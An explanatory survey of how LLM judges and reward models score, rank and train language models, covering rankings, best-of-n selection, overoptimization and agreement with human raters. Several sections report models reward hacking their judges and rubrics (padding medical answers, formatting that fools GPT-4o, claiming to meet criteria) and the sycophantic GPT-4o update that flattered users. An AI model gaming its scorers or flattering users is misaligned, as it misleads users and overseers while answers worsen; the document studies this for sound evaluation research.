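A model's average score can be accurate but far from the score of any single answer. Suppose model X gets a 10 on 40 of MT-Bench's 80 prompts and a 1 on the other 40, while model Y gets a 5 on half and a 6 on half. Both average 5.5, so they tie in the ranking. But if X is excellent at programming and useless at writing, it is the better choice for a programmer and the worse one for a novelist.

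Pairwise scoring has the same problem. If X beats the baseline on half the prompts and loses on the rest, its win rate is 50%, the same as that of a model that ties with the baseline on every prompt.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, looked for uneven performance of this kind on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They sorted the questions into groups on which a model behaved similarly, and checked how much its accuracy varied between groups. When they removed questions that were too similar to others, accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often changed significantly on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. Multiple-choice tests don't need a judge, so a better judge would not solve this problem.

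### From verdicts to ratings

Many rankings use ratings instead of averages. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that connects rewards to human choices in a reward model. Here it gives each model a single rating, chosen so that the gaps between ratings fit the wins and losses as well as possible. Benchmarks often present the result on the Elo scale, known from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

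A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and equal ratings to 50%.

The formula assumes that preferences form a line. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C by even more. A judge's preferences may not obey this rule. In the following invented example, a judge compares three models on 100 prompts per pair, and its preferences form a cycle:

| Pair | Judge's verdicts | Win rate implied by the ratings |
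|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 70 of 100 | A wins 53% |
| B against C | B wins 70 of 100 | B wins 53% |
| C against A | C wins 60 of 100 | C wins 43% |

A has 110 wins in total, B has 100 and C has 90. With the average set at 1000, the best-fitting ratings are about 1023 for A, 1000 for B and 977 for C. The published table would rank A first and C last, without showing that C beats A in 60% of their direct comparisons. If all three margins were 70 to 30, every model would be rated 1000, as if the judge had no preference among them.

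Judges produce cycles on single prompts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared four sets of three models on AlpacaEval's prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of the prompts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's on 21% to 23%. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 on long answers to questions.

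Cycles can be concentrated in a few prompts. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. In the coherence comparisons, 0.8% to 4.1% of all sets of three summaries formed a cycle, but 33% to 50% of the documents had at least one. Even rare cycles would affect many documents, because eight summaries form 56 sets of three. A clearer warning is that Mistral Small's preferences on one document were cyclic in 30% of the sets, slightly more than random choices would produce.

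Averaging over many prompts removes most cycles. Xu and colleagues found none in the overall results for 20 models when GPT-4 Turbo compared every pair in both orders. The invented example therefore exaggerates what usually happens between models. Comparing all pairs and fitting Bradley-Terry ratings also raised the ranking's agreement with Chatbot Arena, measured by Kendall's tau, from 0.821 with a single baseline to 0.863.

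Arena-Hard Auto can't reveal such cycles, because it compares each model only with the baseline. Each model's rating depends only on its own results against that baseline. Before fitting the ratings, the program reduces the five labels to wins and losses and counts "much better" three times as heavily as "better".

The choice of baseline can change the ranking. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline for a newer version of Arena-Hard with 750 prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the resulting rankings' agreement with the human ranking (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model in the set. On about 500 of the prompts it beat every other model, and those prompts give little information about how the other models compare. Models of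 middling strength generally made the best baselines.

### Why a fit of 0.998 proves little

Feuer and colleagues repeated their regression with the final Arena-Hard ratings instead of individual verdicts. The ratings on the five criteria now explained 99.8% of the variation in the overall rating. They conclude that converting verdicts to ratings hides the uncertainty in the original judgments.

Averaging probably explains more of the better fit than the conversion does, because each rating summarizes about 500 verdicts and most of their random noise cancels out. Suppose the models' true average scores differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each overall verdict has a random error of 1 point. Ignoring other variation, the criteria would explain 20% of the differences between single verdicts. Averaging over 500 questions would shrink the error to 0.045 points, and the criteria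 would then explain over 99% of the differences between the models' averages.

The number of models also matters. The team's first model set lists only 12, and the weighted sum has six adjustable numbers. With 12 data points, five random criteria would explain about 45% of the variation on average. The flexible formula has 21 adjustable numbers, so it would fit perfectly (1.000) whatever scores the judge gave.

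Most importantly, the same judge supplies both the criterion scores and the overall verdict. If a judge rated the longer answer higher on every criterion and overall, its scores would fit its verdicts almost perfectly. The fit can therefore show that a judge's ratings are consistent, but not that the higher-rated models give better answers.

### What to publish with a ranking

A histogram of scores, or a table of results by prompt type, would distinguish model X from model Y in the earlier example. Gupta and Kumar likewise recommend reporting a judge's inconsistency on each document as well as the average.

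Rankings also need intervals that show how much the ratings could change with a different choice of prompts. The *bootstrap* is one way to compute them. For a benchmark with 500 prompts, a program draws 500 of them at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates every model's rating. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and reports the range of the middle 95% of each model's ratings. Each time it draws a prompt, it should include all the models' answers to it, so that an unusually hard prompt affects every model in the same draw. Arena-Hard Auto already computes bootstrap intervals, but readers who look only at the ranks will miss them.

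Rerunning the judge on the same prompts does not show whether a ranking would change with different prompts. In Ayyagari's study of ten models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs. But when Ayyagari resampled the prompts as well as the runs, four to six of the nine gaps between neighboring models were too small to establish which model was better, depending on the benchmark. Most of this uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts, not from the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that, with a single baseline, it would take about 1,000 to 1,400 prompts to detect a small difference, where one model wins 55% of the prompts that separate the two.

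*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that adding prompts to a benchmark does not reduce the variation that comes from the judge model, the wording of the judge's prompt and its temperature setting. Ayyagari checked 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 12 held up in every run, but only 8 held up with every judge that tested them. A ranking should therefore include results from more than one judge.

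Scores for each criterion are useful too, provided that the judge can tell the criteria apart. Publishing the correlations between these scores would let readers check this. Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt may help. In Sunkavalli's test on the Brazilian essays, it reduced the typical halo correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. When Feuer and colleagues scored criteria separately, the models' ranking stayed largely the same but their scores changed greatly, so a benchmark's publishers should also state whether they scored the criteria separately.

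## What goes wrong when scores are used to choose or train answers

A ranking of models averages a judge's scores over many prompts, so errors on single answers partly cancel out. Developers also use scores in two ways that let fewer of these errors cancel. In *best-of-n selection*, a model writes n answers to a prompt and the user receives the highest-scoring one. In *reinforcement learning*, training makes a model more likely to write the kinds of answers that a scorer rates highly. Both uses require the scorer to distinguish between several answers to the same prompt, which can be much harder than distinguishing a strong model from a weak one over thousands of prompts.

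### A fair correlation and poor choices

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Three answers came from Llama 3.3-70B, one of them with a different system prompt, and the fourth from the larger Llama 405B. Landesberg treated a reference score from an earlier project as each answer's true quality.

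Over all the answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Landesberg notes that teams often consider a figure around 0.5 good enough to rely on a judge. But the judge chose the best of the four answers for only 31.6% of the prompts, compared with 25% for random choice. Landesberg also calculated the *recovery*, the share of the possible gain that the judge's choices captured:

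recovery = (judge's choices − random choices) / (best choices − random choices)

Recovery is calculated from the average reference scores of the chosen answers. It is 0% for random choice and 100% for perfect choice. GPT-5's recovery was 21%.

An invented example shows how a high correlation can go with bad choices. The last two columns show what remains of each score after subtracting the average for its prompt:

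| Answer | Reference | Judge | Reference, remainder | Judge, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, first | 95 | 85 | +5 | −5 |
| Easy prompt, second | 90 | 95 | 0 | +5 |
| Easy prompt, third | 85 | 90 | −5 | 0 |
| Hard prompt, first | 45 | 50 | +5 | 0 |
| Hard prompt, second | 40 | 45 | 0 | −5 |
| Hard prompt, third | 35 | 55 | −5 | +5 |

The reference and judge scores correlate at 0.95 because both are much higher for the easy prompt. The remainders correlate at −0.5. Choosing by the judge's score selects the second answer to the easy prompt and the third to the hard one, for an average quality of 62.5. Random choice would average 65 and perfect choice 70, so the recovery is −50%.

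In Landesberg's data, the judge's scores and the reference scores had an overall correlation of 0.47, but this fell to 0.27 once each prompt's average was subtracted. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores, so differences between answers to the same prompt contributed only 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the overall correlation. The rest came from agreement about which prompts tended to get better answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to one prompt.

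Ties made the choice harder. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and it gave the same score to both answers in 67% of the pairs that shared a prompt. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the highest score, so the final choice was random. In one of Landesberg's examples, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge scores them all the same, the user gets an answer with a quality of 0.74 on average, instead of 0.90.

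Rescaling the scores to match the reference more closely leaves the answers in the same order, so it doesn't solve this. When Landesberg tried it on five judges, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed.

A test set can also make a judge look better than it is. Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful fifth answer to each prompt, which raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, even though the judge was no better at distinguishing the four similar answers.

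On a sample of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 19% with Llama 3.3-70B as the judge to 69% with GPT-5.2, so a good judge can make best-of-n selection worthwhile. All five judges had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, as Landesberg acknowledges, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference.

### Comparing the answers directly

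Pairwise judging, in which the judge compares two answers directly, can reduce ties. Landesberg tested it on 7,000 pairs of answers that GPT-5 had also scored separately. The share of ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores were equal although the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it nearly always chose one, and 78.5% of its choices were right. The judge could therefore detect many differences that did not appear in its separate scores.

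The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. These pairs raise both recovery figures, so they don't explain the improvement, but recovery for pairs of similar answers is probably below 61%.

With four candidates, the results conflict. Ranking the answers by their pairwise wins raised recovery from 21% to 51% on 3,741 prompts, but almost none of these prompts had all six possible comparisons. In a smaller test with all six, pairwise judging had lower recovery than separate scores, at 12% against 26% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and 69% against 80% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. It also used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was 80% in this test but only 21% on the 5,000 prompts, so such a small test can't establish which method is better.

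Averaging repeated scores is another way to break ties. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer reduced the share with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. But the judge's accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points, so breaking a tie often didn't lead to choosing the better answer.

### When more selection makes answers worse

Choosing the highest-scored answer favors good answers, but it also favors answers whose scores are too high by mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this effect changes as the selection becomes stronger. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold* model, in place of people. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models on its choices, used the proxies to select answers or train the model that writes them, and scored the resulting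 answers with the gold model.

As selection by the proxy became stronger, the proxy's reward kept rising. The gold reward rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For best-of-n selection, it followed the formula

gold reward = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers away from what the model would usually write. The number α is the benefit from a little selection, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh it. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula gives a gold reward of 0.90 for the best of 10 answers, 1.25 for the best of 1,000 and 1.16 for the best of 60,000. The team chose the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted a later test with 60,000.

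Random errors in the proxy would not normally produce such a fall. If true quality and error both follow bell curves of the same width, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better, but higher-scored answers are still better on average. Quality falls only if the highest scores go to answers with some other fault. For instance, a proxy trained only on short and medium-length answers might learn to reward length, and give its highest score to an answer far too long for anyone to read.

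Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger proxies and more training data generally led to better gold rewards, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The gold model is also a reward model, so the experiment shows how one model's scores diverge from another's. The peak might be elsewhere if people judged the answers.

The problem also occurs in methods that train a model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for these methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

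### Different scores for equally good answers

Landesberg's judge often gave equal scores to answers of different quality. Reward models tend to do the opposite and give different scores to equally good answers, which *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls *oversensitivity*. One of the paper's prompts asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, are both correct answers. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer, −18.8, slightly higher than Farah's score.

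Tests of reward models mostly use pairs in which one answer is better, so they don't measure whether a model gives equal rewards to equally good answers. Viswanathan and colleagues measured this with a part of RewardBench 2 in which a prompt can have several correct answers. They counted two rewards as equal if the difference between them was at most 10% of the spread in rewards for that prompt. Skywork V1 scored the correct answer higher in 99.2% of pairs of correct and wrong answers, but gave equal rewards in only 42.4% of pairs of equally good answers.

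In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all the answers are correct, their rewards differ only because of things that should not count, and the model learns from those differences.

To test this, the researchers trained a reward model on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. In 80% of the pairs, the preferred answer followed the instructions better. In the other 20%, both answers did equally well, and the preferred one contained more hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward model. Llama followed instructions better at first, then worse as it hedged more. Early in training, it said the answer to a riddle was most likely a casino. Later, its answer to the same riddle was full of the word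 "possibly".

The team's remedy is to give similar rewards the same value. The reward model runs four times on each answer, each time with a small random part of its network switched off, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the reward is. A program then groups answers whose rewards are probably close together. All answers in a group get the same whole number, and higher groups get higher numbers. In the hedging experiment, this greatly reduced hedging and preserved the ability to follow instructions.

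The team also tried the method with four existing reward models, two training settings and three tests of mathematics and instruction following. Grouped rewards did better than the original ones by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and significantly worse in none, but each figure is an average of only three training runs. In one comparison, accuracy on mathematics was 51.6% with the original rewards and 33.4% with grouped rewards, because a run with grouped rewards failed. The difference was not significant because the results varied so much. Training with the original rewards sometimes failed in the same way.

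Grouping can also hide real differences. With a reward model called GRM, grouping raised the share of equally good answer pairs that received equal rewards from 41% to 79%, but it lowered the share of correct answers scored above wrong ones from 97% to 83%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

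Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and released the update. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday night OpenAI was changing the model's instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

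The test with users may have correctly measured what people liked at the time. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A person might enjoy one flattering answer but come to distrust a model that praises everything.

The thumbs-up reward is a plausible cause, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much it contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither report gives results for the update with and without this reward. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over a model's behavior, even when user tests look good.

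### Training for variety

NoveltyBench and similar tests have also made variety a target for training. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, a 2026 paper on mathematical reasoning, distinguishes between solutions that differ in wording and those that differ in approach. When the researchers trained a model with an LLM judge's diversity score as the reward, the model learned to exploit that judge's preferences instead of broadening its approaches. A wider range of approaches would have been useful, because it improved results when the model had several attempts at a problem.

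Training for variety had a similar result in education. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared math exercises and essay feedback written by models and by people. The models' texts were much more alike. Prompting for diversity and further training made them more varied, but mostly in surface features. Neither the mathematical activities in the exercises nor the revisions requested in the feedback became more varied.

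*ROAM-GRPO* (2026) describes a more successful training method, which slightly widened the range of solutions. The researchers used an LLM judge, Claude Opus 5.5, to count the different solution methods only after training, so the model could not learn the judge's preferences. Compared with ordinary training, the number of methods that led to a correct answer rose by 0.25 per problem on the MATH competition problems and by 0.10 on the harder Omni-MATH. The gain on MATH was 0.84 when wrong solutions were also counted, so much of the added variety did not lead to correct answers.

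*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a reward for diversity in genre, tone and style, and a separate reward for varied names. The researchers also measured how often their LLM judge agreed with human raters about quality and diversity. This check is useful, but a judge that agrees with people about ordinary stories might still overrate stories from a model trained on its scores.

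### Training against a rubric

Developers hoped that rubrics would be harder to exploit than a single overall score, because each criterion is explicit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) applying the rubrics. Every 25 training steps, it measured what share of the criteria newly accepted by the training judge three frontier judges all rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

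The wrongly accepted criteria fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the answer met only part of the criterion. In the second, it seemed to imply the required point but never stated it. In the third, it made a related but different claim.

The stronger judge reduced these mistakes, but the rubric was also flawed. The frontier judges compared the original model with the medical model trained using the stronger judge. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while 9% went to criteria about correctness or things to avoid. No people took part in this comparison, so the preference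 for the original model might partly reflect newer judges' bias against padding. But that bias would not explain why the judges also found more factual errors in the trained model's answers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines how the criteria combine into a reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured its coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the share of available points earned on criteria written for each case, the kind used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria from physicians, such as whether the answer clearly tells a patient to seek emergency care. During training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answer to "My baby has a fever" was over 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

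The usual reward is a weighted sum, so a model can make up for a serious omission with easy points. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is to send the patient to a hospital. An answer that leaves this out loses 10% of the reward, but it can regain that by reminding the patient to drink enough water. The researchers found the same incentive before any training when they edited the original model's answers to 300 cases. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Mentioning an extra medical item without any analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points.

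Grouping the criteria changes this incentive. If the ten criteria form two groups of five, and a group earns points only when the answer meets all five, an answer that omits the hospital loses 50%, and including the reminder can't make up for it. Training with the same criteria in groups recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge give one score for the whole list recovered nearly 40%. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% recovered almost nothing, so their length was not the main problem.

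The team's final method, *ProRubric*, also cancels a group's points if the answer makes a serious mistake, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 35.0 for coverage and 36.8 for appropriateness. Both scores were higher than the ordinary rubric's, but appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced all of these scores, although physicians had written the criteria for appropriateness.

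The effect of rubric training on answer quality varied by field. Two judges given no rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine, but both preferred the trained one in nearly every comparison of creative and other writing. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%.

A rising total score can also hide a decline in one part of the rubric. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that the scores for some groups of criteria fell systematically while the total rose. They recommend comparing answers separately on each group of criteria, so that a group with many criteria doesn't dominate the training.

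As training continues, a rubric may stop distinguishing between answers. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight of a model's answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts after 600 training steps, so the rubric's scores could not train the model to favor one answer over another on those prompts. Some answers had also gained points by stating that they were correct or met the criteria. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) proposes tracking how often all the answers to a prompt receive the same reward, and the share of tied pairs.

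### Stronger judges, ensembles and stopping early

A more capable judge is the most direct remedy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school math problems in 12 combinations of model and judge. Within a family of judges, the larger one accepted fewer wrong answers by the end of training. Still, the judges accepted more and more answers, while accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. These small gains count less against the judges because even training with the correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by only 5.4 points.

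The judge's weak point may also be quite specific. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a model that learned to write headings, bullet points, bold type and sections labeled "Key context:". The judge, GPT-4o, accepted wrong answers as correct when they had this formatting. The team noticed the problem as an odd result in another project, and it never recurred after they replaced the judge with a simpler one.

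An *ensemble* combines several scorers, for example by averaging their scores or using the lowest. It helps if the scorers make different mistakes, so that when one overrates an answer, the others do not. Viswanathan and colleagues found no benefit from averaging four scores in their test of equally good answers, but all four came from the same reward model. Different judges may also share weaknesses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the two made different kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions.

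Another approach is to vary the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to learn to satisfy one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training.

Developers can also stop training before quality falls, but the training score does not show when to stop. In the medical run with the weak judge, the model's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, peaked at step 200. By step 450, the model had lost a quarter of its improvement, while the training judge's score was still rising. To detect this kind of decline, *Rubric Dropout* has a stronger judge from another company score the same answers every 20 steps and watches for a growing gap between the two judges' scores.

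*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a cheaper signal that needs no second judge. The researchers had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how likely the same model was to write them without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier judges' score.

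Many developers add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not improve the gold reward for a given amount of change in the model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* similarly reports that a larger penalty restored the appropriateness of the medical answers only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

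## Checking a judge against human ratings

Fixing a flawed judge requires knowing when it is wrong. The usual way to find out is to have people rate some of the same answers and compare their ratings with the judge's. The result depends on the statistic, the answers chosen and the people who rate them.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and rank correlation

*Percentage agreement* is the share of answers to which a judge and a person give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the other. If a person accepts 90 of 100 answers and a judge picks 90 to accept at random, the two will agree on about 82 answers, 81 that both accept and 1 that both reject. An agreement of 84% would be hardly better than chance.

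*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example, it is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If the person and the judge each accepted only 50 answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark language models' answers as correct or incorrect. On average, two physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for the smaller model (0.618) than for the larger one (0.656).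 The physicians marked only 13.6% of the smaller model's answers as correct, so two of them would often agree by chance that an answer was incorrect.

For numerical scores, researchers often use a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which replaces each score with its rank and measures how well the ranks match. Suppose people grade four answers 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a judge grades them 70, 80, 85 and 95. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, even though the judge's scores average 32.5 points higher. If the judge swapped the top two answers, the correlation would be 0.8. A rank correlation is useful for checking a ranking, but not for checking a rule such as "accept every answer above 75". If the answers come from both easy and hard prompts, a judge can have a high correlation and still choose badly between answers to the same prompt, as in Landesberg's data.

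### Why 85% agreement can go with a kappa of 0.49

Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with human labels on three benchmarks, in a study with about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human choice 84.8% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.489. For every judge, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than percentage agreement. The researchers attribute this gap to chance agreement and conclude that percentage agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell answers apart.

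Chance agreement alone can't explain such a large gap between agreement and kappa. MT-Bench has three labels (the first answer is better, the second is better, or a tie), which the paper describes as balanced. If all three are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and an agreement of 85% gives a kappa of about 0.78. Chance agreement would have to be about 70% for Claude Opus 4.6's agreement of 84.8% to give a kappa of 0.489, and that would require one label to be far more common than the others. The paper also states that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but they lower it.

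A better explanation is that the two statistics cover different comparisons. The percentage leaves out every pair that people called a tie. The paper's definition of kappa mentions no such exclusion, and the results suggest that kappa includes the ties. When two labels are equally common and there are no ties, kappa should be twice the agreement minus 1. RewardBench, another of the three benchmarks, has no ties, and there the rule is accurate to within about 0.04 for all 21 judges. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 has an agreement of 94.3%, which should give a kappa of 0.886, and its reported kappa is 0.879. On MT-Bench, the rule would give Claude Opus 4.6 a kappa of 0.696 if ties played no part, but the reported values are 0.19 to 0.25 lower than the rule predicts.

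Ties could cause a shortfall of this size, as an invented example shows. Suppose people call 20% of the pairs a tie and divide the rest evenly between the two answers. The judge never declares a tie, chooses the first and second answers equally often, and agrees with people on 85% of the pairs they don't call ties. It then agrees with people on 68% of all pairs. Chance agreement is 40%, so kappa is 0.47. Without the ties, kappa would be 0.70, so the chance correction accounts for 15 points of the gap between 85% and 0.47, and the ties account for the other 23.

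So the low kappas probably come largely from judges that choose a winner when people see a tie. This is a weakness when two models are close in quality, but it matters less when one is clearly better. Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa alongside percentage agreement is still sensible if both are calculated from the same comparisons.

The choice of benchmark also affects which judges score well. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but ranked 20th of 21 on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Its MT-Bench rank is weak evidence, because the kappas of the fifth and fifteenth judges there differ by only 0.03. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457), but their kappas on JudgeBench were 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606. Judges that agree equally well with people's preferences can therefore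 differ greatly in their ability to recognize a correct answer.

### Judges that agree mainly with themselves

Running a judge twice is much cheaper than recruiting people, so some developers report how often a judge repeats its verdicts. Norman and colleagues had 17 of the judges evaluate the same pairs three to five times, with the randomness setting at zero. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Yet it chose the answer in one position in about 69% of its comparisons, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose one position 62.5% of the time. On JudgeBench, swapping the answers changed 37% of Qwen 3 8B's verdicts, and its kappa of 0.289 was the third lowest.

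Norman and colleagues recommend measuring any judge's position bias before using it, by showing it each pair of answers in both orders. If a judge's reliability is above 0.95, developers should also confirm that neither position wins 60% or more of the comparisons before calling the judge reliable.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar pattern in two judges small enough to run on a local computer. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times per answer. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But when compared with the average ratings from nine people, Llama's scores correlated at only 0.275 and Qwen's at only 0.340. Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average, and Qwen's were almost 10 points too high.

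The nine people agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs. If they worked independently, noise in their ratings can't explain the judges' low correlations with them. However, both judges date from 2024, and a GPT-2 model with only 124 million parameters wrote all the answers, so the study doesn't show how well current judges agree with people.

### Which people set the standard

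All these comparisons treat human ratings as correct, but groups of people can disagree about which answers are good. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) compares stories by 60 people and 60 language models. The instructions were to write at most five sentences and include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Three groups rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5: two experts (psychology graduate students with creative writing experience), 96 lay raters recruited online, and LLM judges (versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4).

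| Raters | Average for human stories | Average for model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Lay raters | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The judges favored the same group of stories as the lay raters but exaggerated the difference, while the experts favored the other group. A researcher's conclusion about the judges would therefore depend on which raters they were checked against. The three judges agreed closely with each other, so adding more judges of the same kind would not have revealed either discrepancy.

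The researchers used a regression to examine what each group valued. Experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed more in meaning from other stories about the same words. Lay raters and judges gave those stories lower ratings and preferred stories with more distinct words. But the regression did not account for who wrote each story. The models' stories were wordier and more alike than those written by people, so the result may partly reflect the experts' preference for human stories and the other groups' preference for model stories.

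The disagreement may also reflect how many stories each rater read, as well as expertise. The two experts rated all 431 stories, while each lay rater read about 14. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, and a person who reads hundreds of them would probably notice the repetition and tire of it. A lay rater, or a judge that scored each story separately, had much less chance of detecting it.

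The experts may also have marked stories down because they recognized them as a model's work. They identified the type of author correctly 94% of the time, compared with 81% for the lay raters. The lay raters still preferred the models' stories, so recognition alone does not lead to low ratings. Experts may, however, mark down stories they recognize as a model's work more than other readers do.

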